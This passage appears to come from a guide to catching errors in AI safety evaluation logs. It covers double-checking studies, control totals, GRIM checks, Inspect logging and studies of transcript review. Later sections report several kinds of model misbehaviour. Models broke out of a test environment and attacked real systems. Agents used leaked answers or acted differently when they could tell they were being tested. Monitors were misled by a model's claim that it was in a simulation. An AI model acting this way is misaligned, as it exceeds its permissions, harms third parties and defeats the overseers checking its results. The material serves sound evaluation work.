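These results seem to conflict with the poor results for visual checking, possibly because the students in the typing experiments checked their own work, whereas the readers in this trial checked someone else's. The trial had no group that worked without a check, so it can't show how much either method helped. About one item in six or seven was still wrong, presumably because two people can misunderstand the same passage.

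*Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* reports a randomised trial of a task closer to labelling chatbot answers. Each participant read 100 study summaries and used written criteria to decide which were relevant to a review. People working alone missed 13 percent of the relevant studies. If a grader missed harmful answers at that rate, one or two out of 12 would be left out of the log.

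Many of those misses were probably misjudgments rather than recording errors, but having a second person grade the answers can catch both. A colleague who rereads trial 118 in the company's log could notice that "safe" was the wrong label, whether the original grader mistyped it or misunderstood the answer.

The colleague should preferably work without seeing the first labels. The trial of paired readers gives little reason to expect this to make the final labels more accurate, but working this way shows how often two people disagree. A colleague who sees a long column of "safe" labels may also let doubtful ones stand.

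### Inspecting the formulas

A second set of labels won't fix an error in the formula that counts them, but inspecting the spreadsheet can reveal it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent.

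The groups found no new errors in their meetings, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. Three people could therefore skip the meeting and combine their lists, which would take less time.

If the students had missed errors independently, three of them together would have found about 95 percent (1 − 0.37³). They found only 83 percent because they tended to miss the same ones. Panko cites another study in which experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than 10 percent of them, and even the simplest by fewer than 60 percent. Nobody found all 14. Adding inspectors helps less when an error is hard for everyone to find.

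Two independent inspections can also give a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose one person finds six errors, another finds five, and four of these are the same. The second person therefore found two-thirds of the errors that the first person found. If the second person also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 7.5 in total, and the two have found seven of them. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both people to see.

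Panko and Halverson (1996) studied people building spreadsheets together rather than inspecting them. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, 132 business students built an income forecast alone, in pairs or in groups of four.

| Students working | Cells with errors | Spreadsheets with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.6% | 79% |
| In pairs | 3.8% | 78% |
| In fours | 1.9% | 64% |

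The pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone, but groups of four made significantly fewer errors. The experiment had only 23 pairs and 11 groups of four, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from working in pairs. Panko's later experiment on overconfidence found a much larger improvement for groups of three.

The 1996 experiment suggests why a second person watching may not catch typing mistakes. The mistakes happened very quickly, often while the other members were looking away. A colleague who sits next to the employee and watches them enter 200 labels would probably miss slips for the same reason.

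The Dartmouth audits provide evidence from spreadsheets in real use, but they had no comparison group. Powell and colleagues recorded how their auditors found each of the 483 mistakes. Maps of formula patterns revealed 44 percent, and two sets of automated tests revealed another 37 percent. The auditors found 18 percent by reading the remaining formulas, but they did this last, after the easier mistakes had been found.

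The maps rarely raised false alarms, but 90 percent of the warnings from the main automated tests pointed to correct cells. The tests also missed 64 percent of the actual errors.

Few ad hoc logs need an audit lasting several hours. The company's log has only one formula, which two people can each read in a minute. They should compare it with a written statement of what it is meant to count, because C181 looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the last trial is in row 201.

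### Testing a formula by changing a label

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues developed a way for people without training in software testing to test spreadsheets. The user ticks a cell when its value looks right for the current inputs, and the colour of the cell's border shows how thoroughly the user has tested its formula. In their experiments, people who had this feedback tested more effectively and were less overconfident than people who didn't.

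The same researchers studied assertions, which are rules about what a cell may contain. For example, if a user states that a percentage must be between 0 and 100, the spreadsheet marks any value outside that range. People with assertions were better at finding and fixing planted faults. These experiments used small spreadsheets in research software, so they support the general idea more than any particular feature of Excel.

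A tester can do something similar by hand. The tester changes the last label in a copy of the log from "safe" to "harmful". If the log has 200 trials, the score should rise by 0.5 percentage points. If the formula stops at row 181, the score won't change, and the tester will know that something is wrong.

Powell and colleagues found that changing inputs during their audits revealed few errors. In many of their spreadsheets, however, the auditors struggled to tell inputs and outputs from other numbers. This isn't a problem in a log with one column of labels and one score. Even there, changing an input wouldn't reveal a stray space in another row.

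### Checking a result before publication

The evidence for statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values in psychology papers, comes from its use in the field. LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) reports that the program checks a paper in seconds and that two leading psychology journals had begun using it in peer review. *statcheck on the web* (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2024) describes a version that can scan folders of articles.

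Michèle Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts then studied whether errors became less common in journals that used the program. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares two journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, before and after the adoption. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Both ordinary mismatches and mismatches that affected statistical significance fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

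This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the journals chose to adopt the program. Their editors may have cared more about accuracy and tightened other rules at the same time. An author could also make a mismatch disappear by reporting the result in a form the program can't read. The study describes its findings as "preliminary support".

*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024) agrees that copying mistakes are probably the most common cause of mismatches, but argues that the program also flags correct results. One reason is that researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values, as they should, and the adjusted values no longer match the other numbers. A flag is therefore a reason to check the original result, and changing the number just to clear the flag could introduce an error.

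Evaluation logs rarely contain p-values, but simpler numbers can also be checked for consistency. If a summary gives the number of harmful answers, the number of trials and a percentage, anyone can check whether the three agree.

### Counts that must add up

For the company's log, the control total is 200, so the "safe", "harmful" and "unclear" labels should add up to that number. In the log that turned a true rate of 6 percent into 4.5 percent, the employee could have added this formula beside the score:

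=COUNTIF(C2:C181,"safe") + COUNTIF(C2:C181,"harmful") + COUNTIF(C2:C181,"unclear")

The total is 179 because the range is too short to include 20 of the labels and a stray space keeps one more from being counted. If the employee extends both formulas to row 201, the total rises to 199, so one label is still missing. Once the employee removes the space, the total is 200, including 12 harmful answers.

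The check works only if it counts labels the same way the score does. If the employee had counted every filled cell from C2 to C201, the result would have been 200 and both errors would have stayed hidden. The expected number should also come from outside the log, such as from the list of prompts, because comparing the number of labels with the number of rows in the log would not reveal a deleted row.

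Checking the total for each part of the log can reveal mistakes that checking only the overall total would miss. If the company planned 150 prompts about medicine and 50 about privacy, a log with 151 and 49 has the right overall total but contains a mistake.

Published numbers sometimes fail such a check. Powell and colleagues write that the main automated tests identified 1,757 of the 4,855 wrong cells and missed 3,089. These add up to 4,846, nine too few. The second number should be 3,098, so someone apparently swapped the last two digits. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, which makes such mistakes easy to recognise. The 64 percent figure for missed cells is correct either way.

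No experiment appears to have measured how many errors control totals prevent. Even without one, it is clear that 179 labels for 200 trials means some labels are missing. An experiment could test whether busy people compare the totals and look for the cause when they differ.

### Percentages that can't occur

Nick Brown and James Heathers developed the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, to check averages in published research. It works because an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. A failure rate is this kind of average, since each trial counts as 0 or 1.

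With *n* trials, a reported percentage is possible only if some whole number of failures *k* produces it after rounding:

100 × *k* / *n* = reported percentage

Suppose the company reports that 4.7 percent of 200 answers were harmful. Nine harmful answers would be 4.5 percent and ten would be 5.0 percent, so 4.7 percent is impossible. Either someone miscopied the percentage or the total wasn't 200. Nine out of 190 to 193 would give 4.7 percent, so the employee may have left out trials that timed out.

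Only 201 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 can result from 200 trials, so the test would catch about four in five percentages chosen at random. It would catch someone typing 5.4 instead of 4.5, but not 4.0 instead of 5.0, because eight harmful answers out of 200 is 4.0 percent. It also can't detect a mistake made before the division, so the company's false 4.5 percent passes because nine out of 200 is 4.5 percent.

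The test's usefulness also depends on rounding. If the company reports whole percentages, the test can't detect errors in a result from 200 trials, because every whole percentage is possible. With one decimal place, it stops being useful at around 1,000 trials. It also doesn't apply to an average of several rates, such as the figures that Apollo Research averaged across test environments.

The GRIM check needs the average, the sample size and the type of data, which can be hard to find in published papers because they often appear in different places. Pleunes's thesis at Leiden University describes an attempt to automate GRIM with AI that detected few of the real inconsistencies for this reason. A tester has all three pieces of information in the log, so the check takes seconds.

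### How many "safe" labels to reread

The arithmetic checks can't find a wrong label, so someone has to reread the transcripts. When time is short, the team can reread a random sample of the answers recorded as safe, but finding no errors in the sample is only partial evidence that the rest were labeled correctly.

Suppose the log contains nine "harmful" labels, one "unclear" and 190 "safe". A colleague rereads 60 of the 190 safe answers, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If *K* of the 190 were really harmful, the chance of missing all of them would be:

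(130/190) × (129/189) × (128/188) × … , with *K* fractions in all

This chance is 6.7 percent for seven hidden failures and 4.5 percent for eight, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the colleague can rule out eight or more but not seven. The failure rate in the log is 4.5 percent, but after a clean check of 60 answers, the true number of harmful answers could still be 16, or 8 percent.

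A single hidden failure is enough to change this company's verdict. If there is only one, the sample of 60 has a 32 percent chance of including it. The table shows how many answers labelled safe someone would have to reread, without finding a mistake, to rule out a false pass with 95 percent confidence. It assumes 200 trials, no "unclear" labels and the company's rule that ten harmful answers are a fail.

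| Harmful answers recorded | Hidden failures that would change the verdict | Safe answers to reread |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 182 of 191 |
| 8 | 2 | 149 of 192 |
| 5 | 5 | 87 of 195 |
| 2 | 8 | 61 of 198 |
| 0 | 10 | 51 of 200 |

A sample is therefore useful when the score is far from the threshold. When it is close, the team might as well reread everything.

These figures also assume that the second reader never misses a harmful answer. If the reader caught only 60 percent of them, the average detection rate in spreadsheet inspections, finding no harmful answers in a sample of 60 could no longer rule out about 13 hidden failures. That rate comes from a different task, and a dangerous answer may be easier to notice than a faulty formula. At a minimum, the second reader should be someone other than the person who gave the first labels.

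Checking a random sample can reveal errors even after careful work. For *Creating clear and informative image-based figures for scientific publications*, two people independently recorded information from each article and agreed on the answers. A third person then checked a random 10 percent of the articles and found that 3 to 5 percent of the agreed answers were wrong, depending on the field.

If the colleague finds one hidden failure in the 60 answers, the best estimate is about three in all 190. Correcting only that label would leave the others wrong. Rereading all the "harmful" labels but only a third of the "safe" ones would also be selective checking. Any mistake that could affect the verdict is a reason to reread the whole log.

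### Popular advice with little evidence

The most common advice is probably to be careful, and the evidence suggests that it does little. Panko and Ordway write that working more carefully reduces error rates only modestly. In the data-entry experiments, students who typed everything once were told to put accuracy before speed, but they still made far more errors than those who used double entry. In Panko's experiment on overconfidence, warning students about earlier failures seems to have helped somewhat, but most still made mistakes.

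Avoiding a rush may help more. Panko cites engineering estimates that moderately high stress doubles experienced people's error rate on step-by-step tasks and quadruples novices' error rate. These estimates could be a reason not to leave grading until the night before a launch, but they are rough multipliers from a handbook.

Advice on organising spreadsheets is mostly expert opinion. The best-known example is *Data Organization in Spreadsheets* (2018) by Karl Broman and Kara Woo. They recommend putting one thing in each cell, leaving no cells empty, using consistent names and dates, keeping calculations out of the original data file, making backups, and restricting what people can type into a cell. The advice is sensible, but the article doesn't measure whether people who follow it make fewer errors.

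Some of these recommendations would clearly have prevented mistakes described earlier. For example, a rule against empty cells would have required the employee to write "timed out" instead of leaving a blank, which Excel's AVERAGE function ignores. Other advice, such as naming files consistently, might help people find the right version of a log, but nobody appears to have tested how much difference it makes, or how much general checklists for evaluation logs help. A checklist that includes a control total may be useful because of that total, but a tired person can tick a box for "Have you checked the data?" without checking the data.

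A fixed list of labels has somewhat better support. *Checking for quality*, a textbook chapter, recommends rules that require certain cells to be filled, prevent duplicates and allow only values from a set list. In the company's log, a set list would reject "harmfull" or a label with a stray space. Excel can enforce the list with a drop-down menu, but pasted text can bypass it. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms*, concluded that automated form reading could replace double entry when highly structured forms contained only check boxes and numerical codes. This suggests that simple, fixed choices are easier to record accurately, but it doesn't show whether a drop-down menu would reduce errors in a log.

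Panko wrote in 2000 that some unproven remedies appeal to people because they are easy but are unlikely to work, and in 2016 he called for rejecting any remedy that lacked rigorous proof. That standard would be too strict for a small team, because keeping transcripts takes almost no effort and without them nobody can reread an answer. But his objection is fair when a team assumes a tidy spreadsheet doesn't need checking.

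### A short procedure for a small team

The steps below would suit a test like the company's. The last column shows what kind of evidence supports each one. Any experiments listed there were done in other kinds of work.

| Step | What to do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the rules | Before testing, write down the number of trials, what counts as harmful, the threshold and how to treat missing trials. | Reasoning |
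| 2. Use one row per trial | Record the prompt, the model, the settings, the date and the grader. Give a second attempt its own row. | Expert advice |
| 3. Keep the transcripts | Save the full text of every answer and don't edit it. | Reasoning |
| 4. Fix the labels | Let graders choose from a short list that includes "unclear" and "no answer". | Expert advice and indirect evidence |
| 5. Check the total | Count the labels with the same range and matching rule as the score, and compare the result with the planned number of trials. | Arithmetic |
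| 6. Check the formulas | Have two people read them separately, then change the last label in a copy and see whether the score moves. | Experiments for inspection and testing |
| 7. Label a sample again | Have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels. Reread everything if the score is near the threshold or a mistake could affect the verdict. | Experiments for a second reader, arithmetic for the sample size |

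Most of these steps take minutes. Step 7 takes the longest, about an hour for 60 answers at a minute each, or a little over three hours for all 200. The team can mix the answers recorded as harmful with the sample of those recorded as safe to keep the second person from guessing the first labels.

The rule for missing trials should specify which ones the team will rerun and how it will handle any that are still missing afterward. A simple version is to rerun each timeout once, then report the score twice, first counting the remaining gaps as safe and then as harmful. If nine of the 200 trials produced harmful answers and three are still missing, the failure rate is between 4.5 and 6 percent. Because that range includes the 5 percent threshold, the company can't yet call the result a pass.

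## Do automatic logging and AI checkers solve the problem?

Much of this procedure makes up for mistakes people make when keeping records by hand. An evaluation framework, which is software that runs a test and stores the results, avoids many of these mistakes. AI models can also check the stored transcripts for mistakes. But a framework applies whatever scoring rule the tester gives it, even if the rule is wrong, and AI checkers miss some mistakes and report some that aren't there.

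### What a framework records

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, develops a free framework called Inspect. The tester writes a short program that specifies the prompts, the model and the scoring rule. Inspect then sends the prompts, collects the answers and scores them. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect also logs every run by default.

| What the log contains | Error this prevents in a hand-kept log |
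|---|---|
| The task, the model's name, the time and the settings | Losing the settings or crediting an answer to the wrong model |
| Each trial's prompt, answer, target and score | Cutting an answer short while copying it, or entering labels one row too low |
| Whether the run succeeded, with any error messages | Mistaking a crashed run for a finished one |
| Overall results calculated from the scores | Using a formula that stops at row 181 |
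| The history of every edited score | Typing over a label without leaving a trace |

With Inspect, the company's employee would not have copied the answer from trial 118 out of a chat window. If someone later changed the answer's score with Inspect's editing function, the log would keep the old score, the editor's name and the reason, and Inspect would recalculate the results.

Nobody appears to have compared error rates in Inspect logs with those in logs kept by hand. But a program that saves each answer as it arrives removes the chance of a copying error at that step.

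### What the tester can still get wrong

Inspect applies whatever definition of "harmful" the company gives it. If that definition leaves out dangerous advice that comes with a warning, the log won't label such advice harmful. Parsing mistakes can also happen inside a framework like Inspect. The script that read "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" in Aamir and Bin Adil's study would have produced the same wrong labels there.

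Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name without announcing it. An automatic log can therefore record the requested name correctly for two runs that used different models.

Someone also has to decide how to count missing answers. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists one command that excludes chosen trials of a finished run from the results and another that scores them as empty attempts. In the earlier example, 12 of 100 trials produced harmful answers and 20 timed out. Excluding the timed-out trials would give a failure rate of 15 percent, while scoring them as empty attempts would give 12 percent if the scoring rule treats an empty answer as safe.

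Restarting an interrupted run can also match finished trials with the wrong prompts. Inspect can reuse those trials, but if the tester relies on automatic numbering and shuffles the prompts before restarting, number 118 may now belong to a different prompt. Inspect detects this if the tester used Inspect's shuffling function, but not if the tester shuffled the prompts some other way.

Many testers will also want to move the results into a table, where the same spreadsheet errors can occur. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains how to do this and includes an example that keeps only successful runs. Suppose the company splits its 200 prompts into five runs of 40, and one run crashes just before the end. The filter drops the whole run, including three of the 12 harmful answers. An employee who divides the remaining nine by the planned 200 gets 4.5 percent, and the model wrongly passes. Dividing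 by the 160 trials in the table would give 5.6 percent.

Frameworks have bugs too. UK AISI has fixed bugs in Inspect, including a function that missed some trials when reading a log and a fault that let an AI system's commands go unrecorded in the transcript. Kapoor and colleagues also found serious bugs in the logging software they used. It is therefore still worth checking a control total when software keeps the log.

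### Going back over stored transcripts

Stored transcripts let testers correct a grading mistake without rerunning the test, as Aamir and Bin Adil did. Their AI grader needed only about 1,000 requests per tested model, at negligible cost. Regrading also avoids chance variation in the answers, because only the labels change.

Evaluators can also use transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test ran. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day of starting.

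In these tests, the model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In six runs, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Nobody could have learned of these break-ins from scores that recorded only whether a model found the text.

However, the transcripts were useful only once someone read them. The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

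Anthropic later discovered that the July review had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI system used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

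Keeping the full text also allowed Anthropic to revise its explanation. In July, it had written that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later reread the transcripts and reran parts of them with the evidence changed to make the environment look more real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and that its own earlier claims had been too strong.

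### What readers of agent logs have found

Transcripts matter even more in tests of agents, AI systems that use tools and take many steps on their own, because a reader can learn little from an agent's final answer about how it got there. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used an AI tool to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of what it flagged by hand.

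In eight cases on one benchmark, an agent found the correct answer in a published copy of the test or a paper about it. In roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, although it might have failed anyway. Some agents that declined to answer lost points because one set of instructions required them to leave the answer blank while another led them to write an explanation, which the scoring software marked wrong.

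The most serious problem found was in an agent that came with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff. The agent's built-in examples included real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after they had finished running the agent, and they had to discard its results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked more closely at the airline version of τ-bench. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. AI models read the transcripts to judge whether the grading was right, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

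- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading was wrong.

The measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the average across 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. It nearly doubled because agents could hardly ever complete the faulty tasks reliably. The average agent reliably completed 10.4 of the 50 original tasks, and 10 of those 10.4 were among the 25 sound tasks.

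Scores can also hide differences in safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes another fault, which may have affected a safety test directly. Error messages in AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, contained a file path with the word "benchmark". A model that read the path could work out that it was being tested and might behave better than usual.

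Most of these are faults in the tests rather than recording errors. The logs accurately recorded what happened, and they were detailed enough for people to find the faults by reading them.

### How reliable are AI readers?

No team can read millions of transcripts by hand, so the accuracy of AI readers matters. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured this accuracy for four kinds of fault. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read transcripts from six benchmarks, and people labelled some of the transcripts for comparison. In the table, "found" is the share of faulty transcripts that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of sound transcripts that it flagged.

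| Fault | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| The answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| A tool was broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Neither model was consistently better, and the margins of error are wide. For broken tools, GPT-5.4's true detection rate could be anywhere from 42 to 100 percent. Newer models may do better, but a tester would have to measure that.

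Because sound transcripts far outnumber faulty ones, even a false-alarm rate of 11 percent can make most warnings wrong. The published scores imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's warnings about broken tools was right. Some false alarms occurred because the AI checkers lacked background on the task. In a hacking benchmark, for example, they flagged almost every transcript for access to forbidden information, although looking for such information was part of the task.

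The comparison may also make the AI readers look better than they are. The people who labelled these transcripts could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them, and they may themselves have missed faults in long transcripts.

These results don't directly measure how well a model would find recording errors in the company's log, but they allow a rough guess. Suppose three of the 200 labels are wrong, and an AI reader finds wrong labels as accurately as GPT-5.4 found visible answers. It would probably catch two of the three and also flag about 32 correct labels. The employee would then read about 34 transcripts to fix two mistakes, which is still much quicker than rereading all 200.

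An AI checker that reads only transcripts can't find every kind of error. Mohl and colleagues note that their method misses faults in the scoring software, which don't appear in the transcript. It would also miss a spreadsheet formula that stops at row 181. A model could look for that error in the spreadsheet itself, but we can't infer how often it would succeed from its accuracy on transcripts. An AI model did flag the reversed honesty caption in Anthropic's system card when asked, but one success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

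### A grader with nowhere to put its findings

Zhang and colleagues' study of the coffee brand's ordering agent gives the clearest account of how an AI grader can detect a problem that its verdict does not reflect. The researchers used software to generate conversations of five to nine customer messages in English and Mandarin, covering 34 kinds of situation. An AI grader scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the request, matched the brand's tone and personalised its replies. For comparison, reviewers read the full transcripts and recorded recurring problems.

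In one batch, the automatic check caught two of the nine patterns that the reviewers found. It did better with problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, and worst with problems that require comparing several messages. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms the order anyway. A grader has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart to see the danger.

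The scoring form made this worse because it had no category for safety or for mistakes in handling an order. The AI grader noted 125 suspected faults in the later set of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, and the grader marked 113 of those 114 as problems with the brand's tone. Better categories alone would not have changed the final verdict, since it did not depend on the scores.

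The study covers one agent, and two out of nine is too small a sample for a precise rate, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 to 55 percent. The reviewers also left out problems that occurred only once. The result of zero failures in 100 conversations mostly reflects how the company had connected its software, so it is weak evidence of what AI graders can notice.

The same thing could happen in a small safety test. If an AI grader can answer only "safe" or "harmful", it cannot report that a transcript breaks off halfway. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category with room for an explanation, which someone then has to read.

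### When a model works on safety tests

Developers increasingly use AI models to build and repair the tests themselves. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it used the model extensively to debug its evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own results. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence that the model had such goals.

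It also describes the more ordinary danger that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", which could happen even with a well-aligned model. For example, the company's employee might ask a chatbot to fix the counting formula, get back one that runs, and not notice that it now counts "unclear" as "safe".

A model that checks the log could also skip rows without reporting it, so "no errors found" doesn't prove that the model read all 200.

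A model's explanations can mislead an AI checker too. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Another type of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

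### What a person still has to check

Someone has to read a few transcripts before deciding what the software should look for. Dubois and colleagues describe a hacking test in which models scored unexpectedly low. When they read the transcripts, they found that some models had refused to carry out key steps. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed many refusals that used other words. Without the first reading, they might have mistaken the low scores for a lack of skill.

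A person also has to test the AI reader. Dubois and colleagues recommend comparing its verdicts with human labels, preferably from people who haven't seen those verdicts. The comparison should include transcripts that the AI reader didn't flag, because its misses are there. The team should repeat the comparison whenever it switches to another model. A small team could also change ten labels in a copy of its log and count how many of the changes the AI reader finds, much as Mohl and colleagues planted faults in transcripts while developing their method.

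The detection rate determines how much a clean result means. If a share *p* of transcripts is faulty and the reader catches a share *s* of those, the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is:

P(no faults found) = (1 − *p* × *s*)^*n*

Mohl and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate how many transcripts a team must check, without finding a fault, to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent are faulty. A person who catches 80 percent of faults needs about 75 transcripts, and an AI reader that catches half needs about 120. Sonnet 4.6 caught 17 percent of broken tools, and a checker with that rate needs about 350 transcripts, more than the company's whole test.

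The final number also needs checking, because people often copy it from the log by hand. OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-5 showed the wrong deception rate, and someone could have caught the error in a minute by comparing the chart with the system card.
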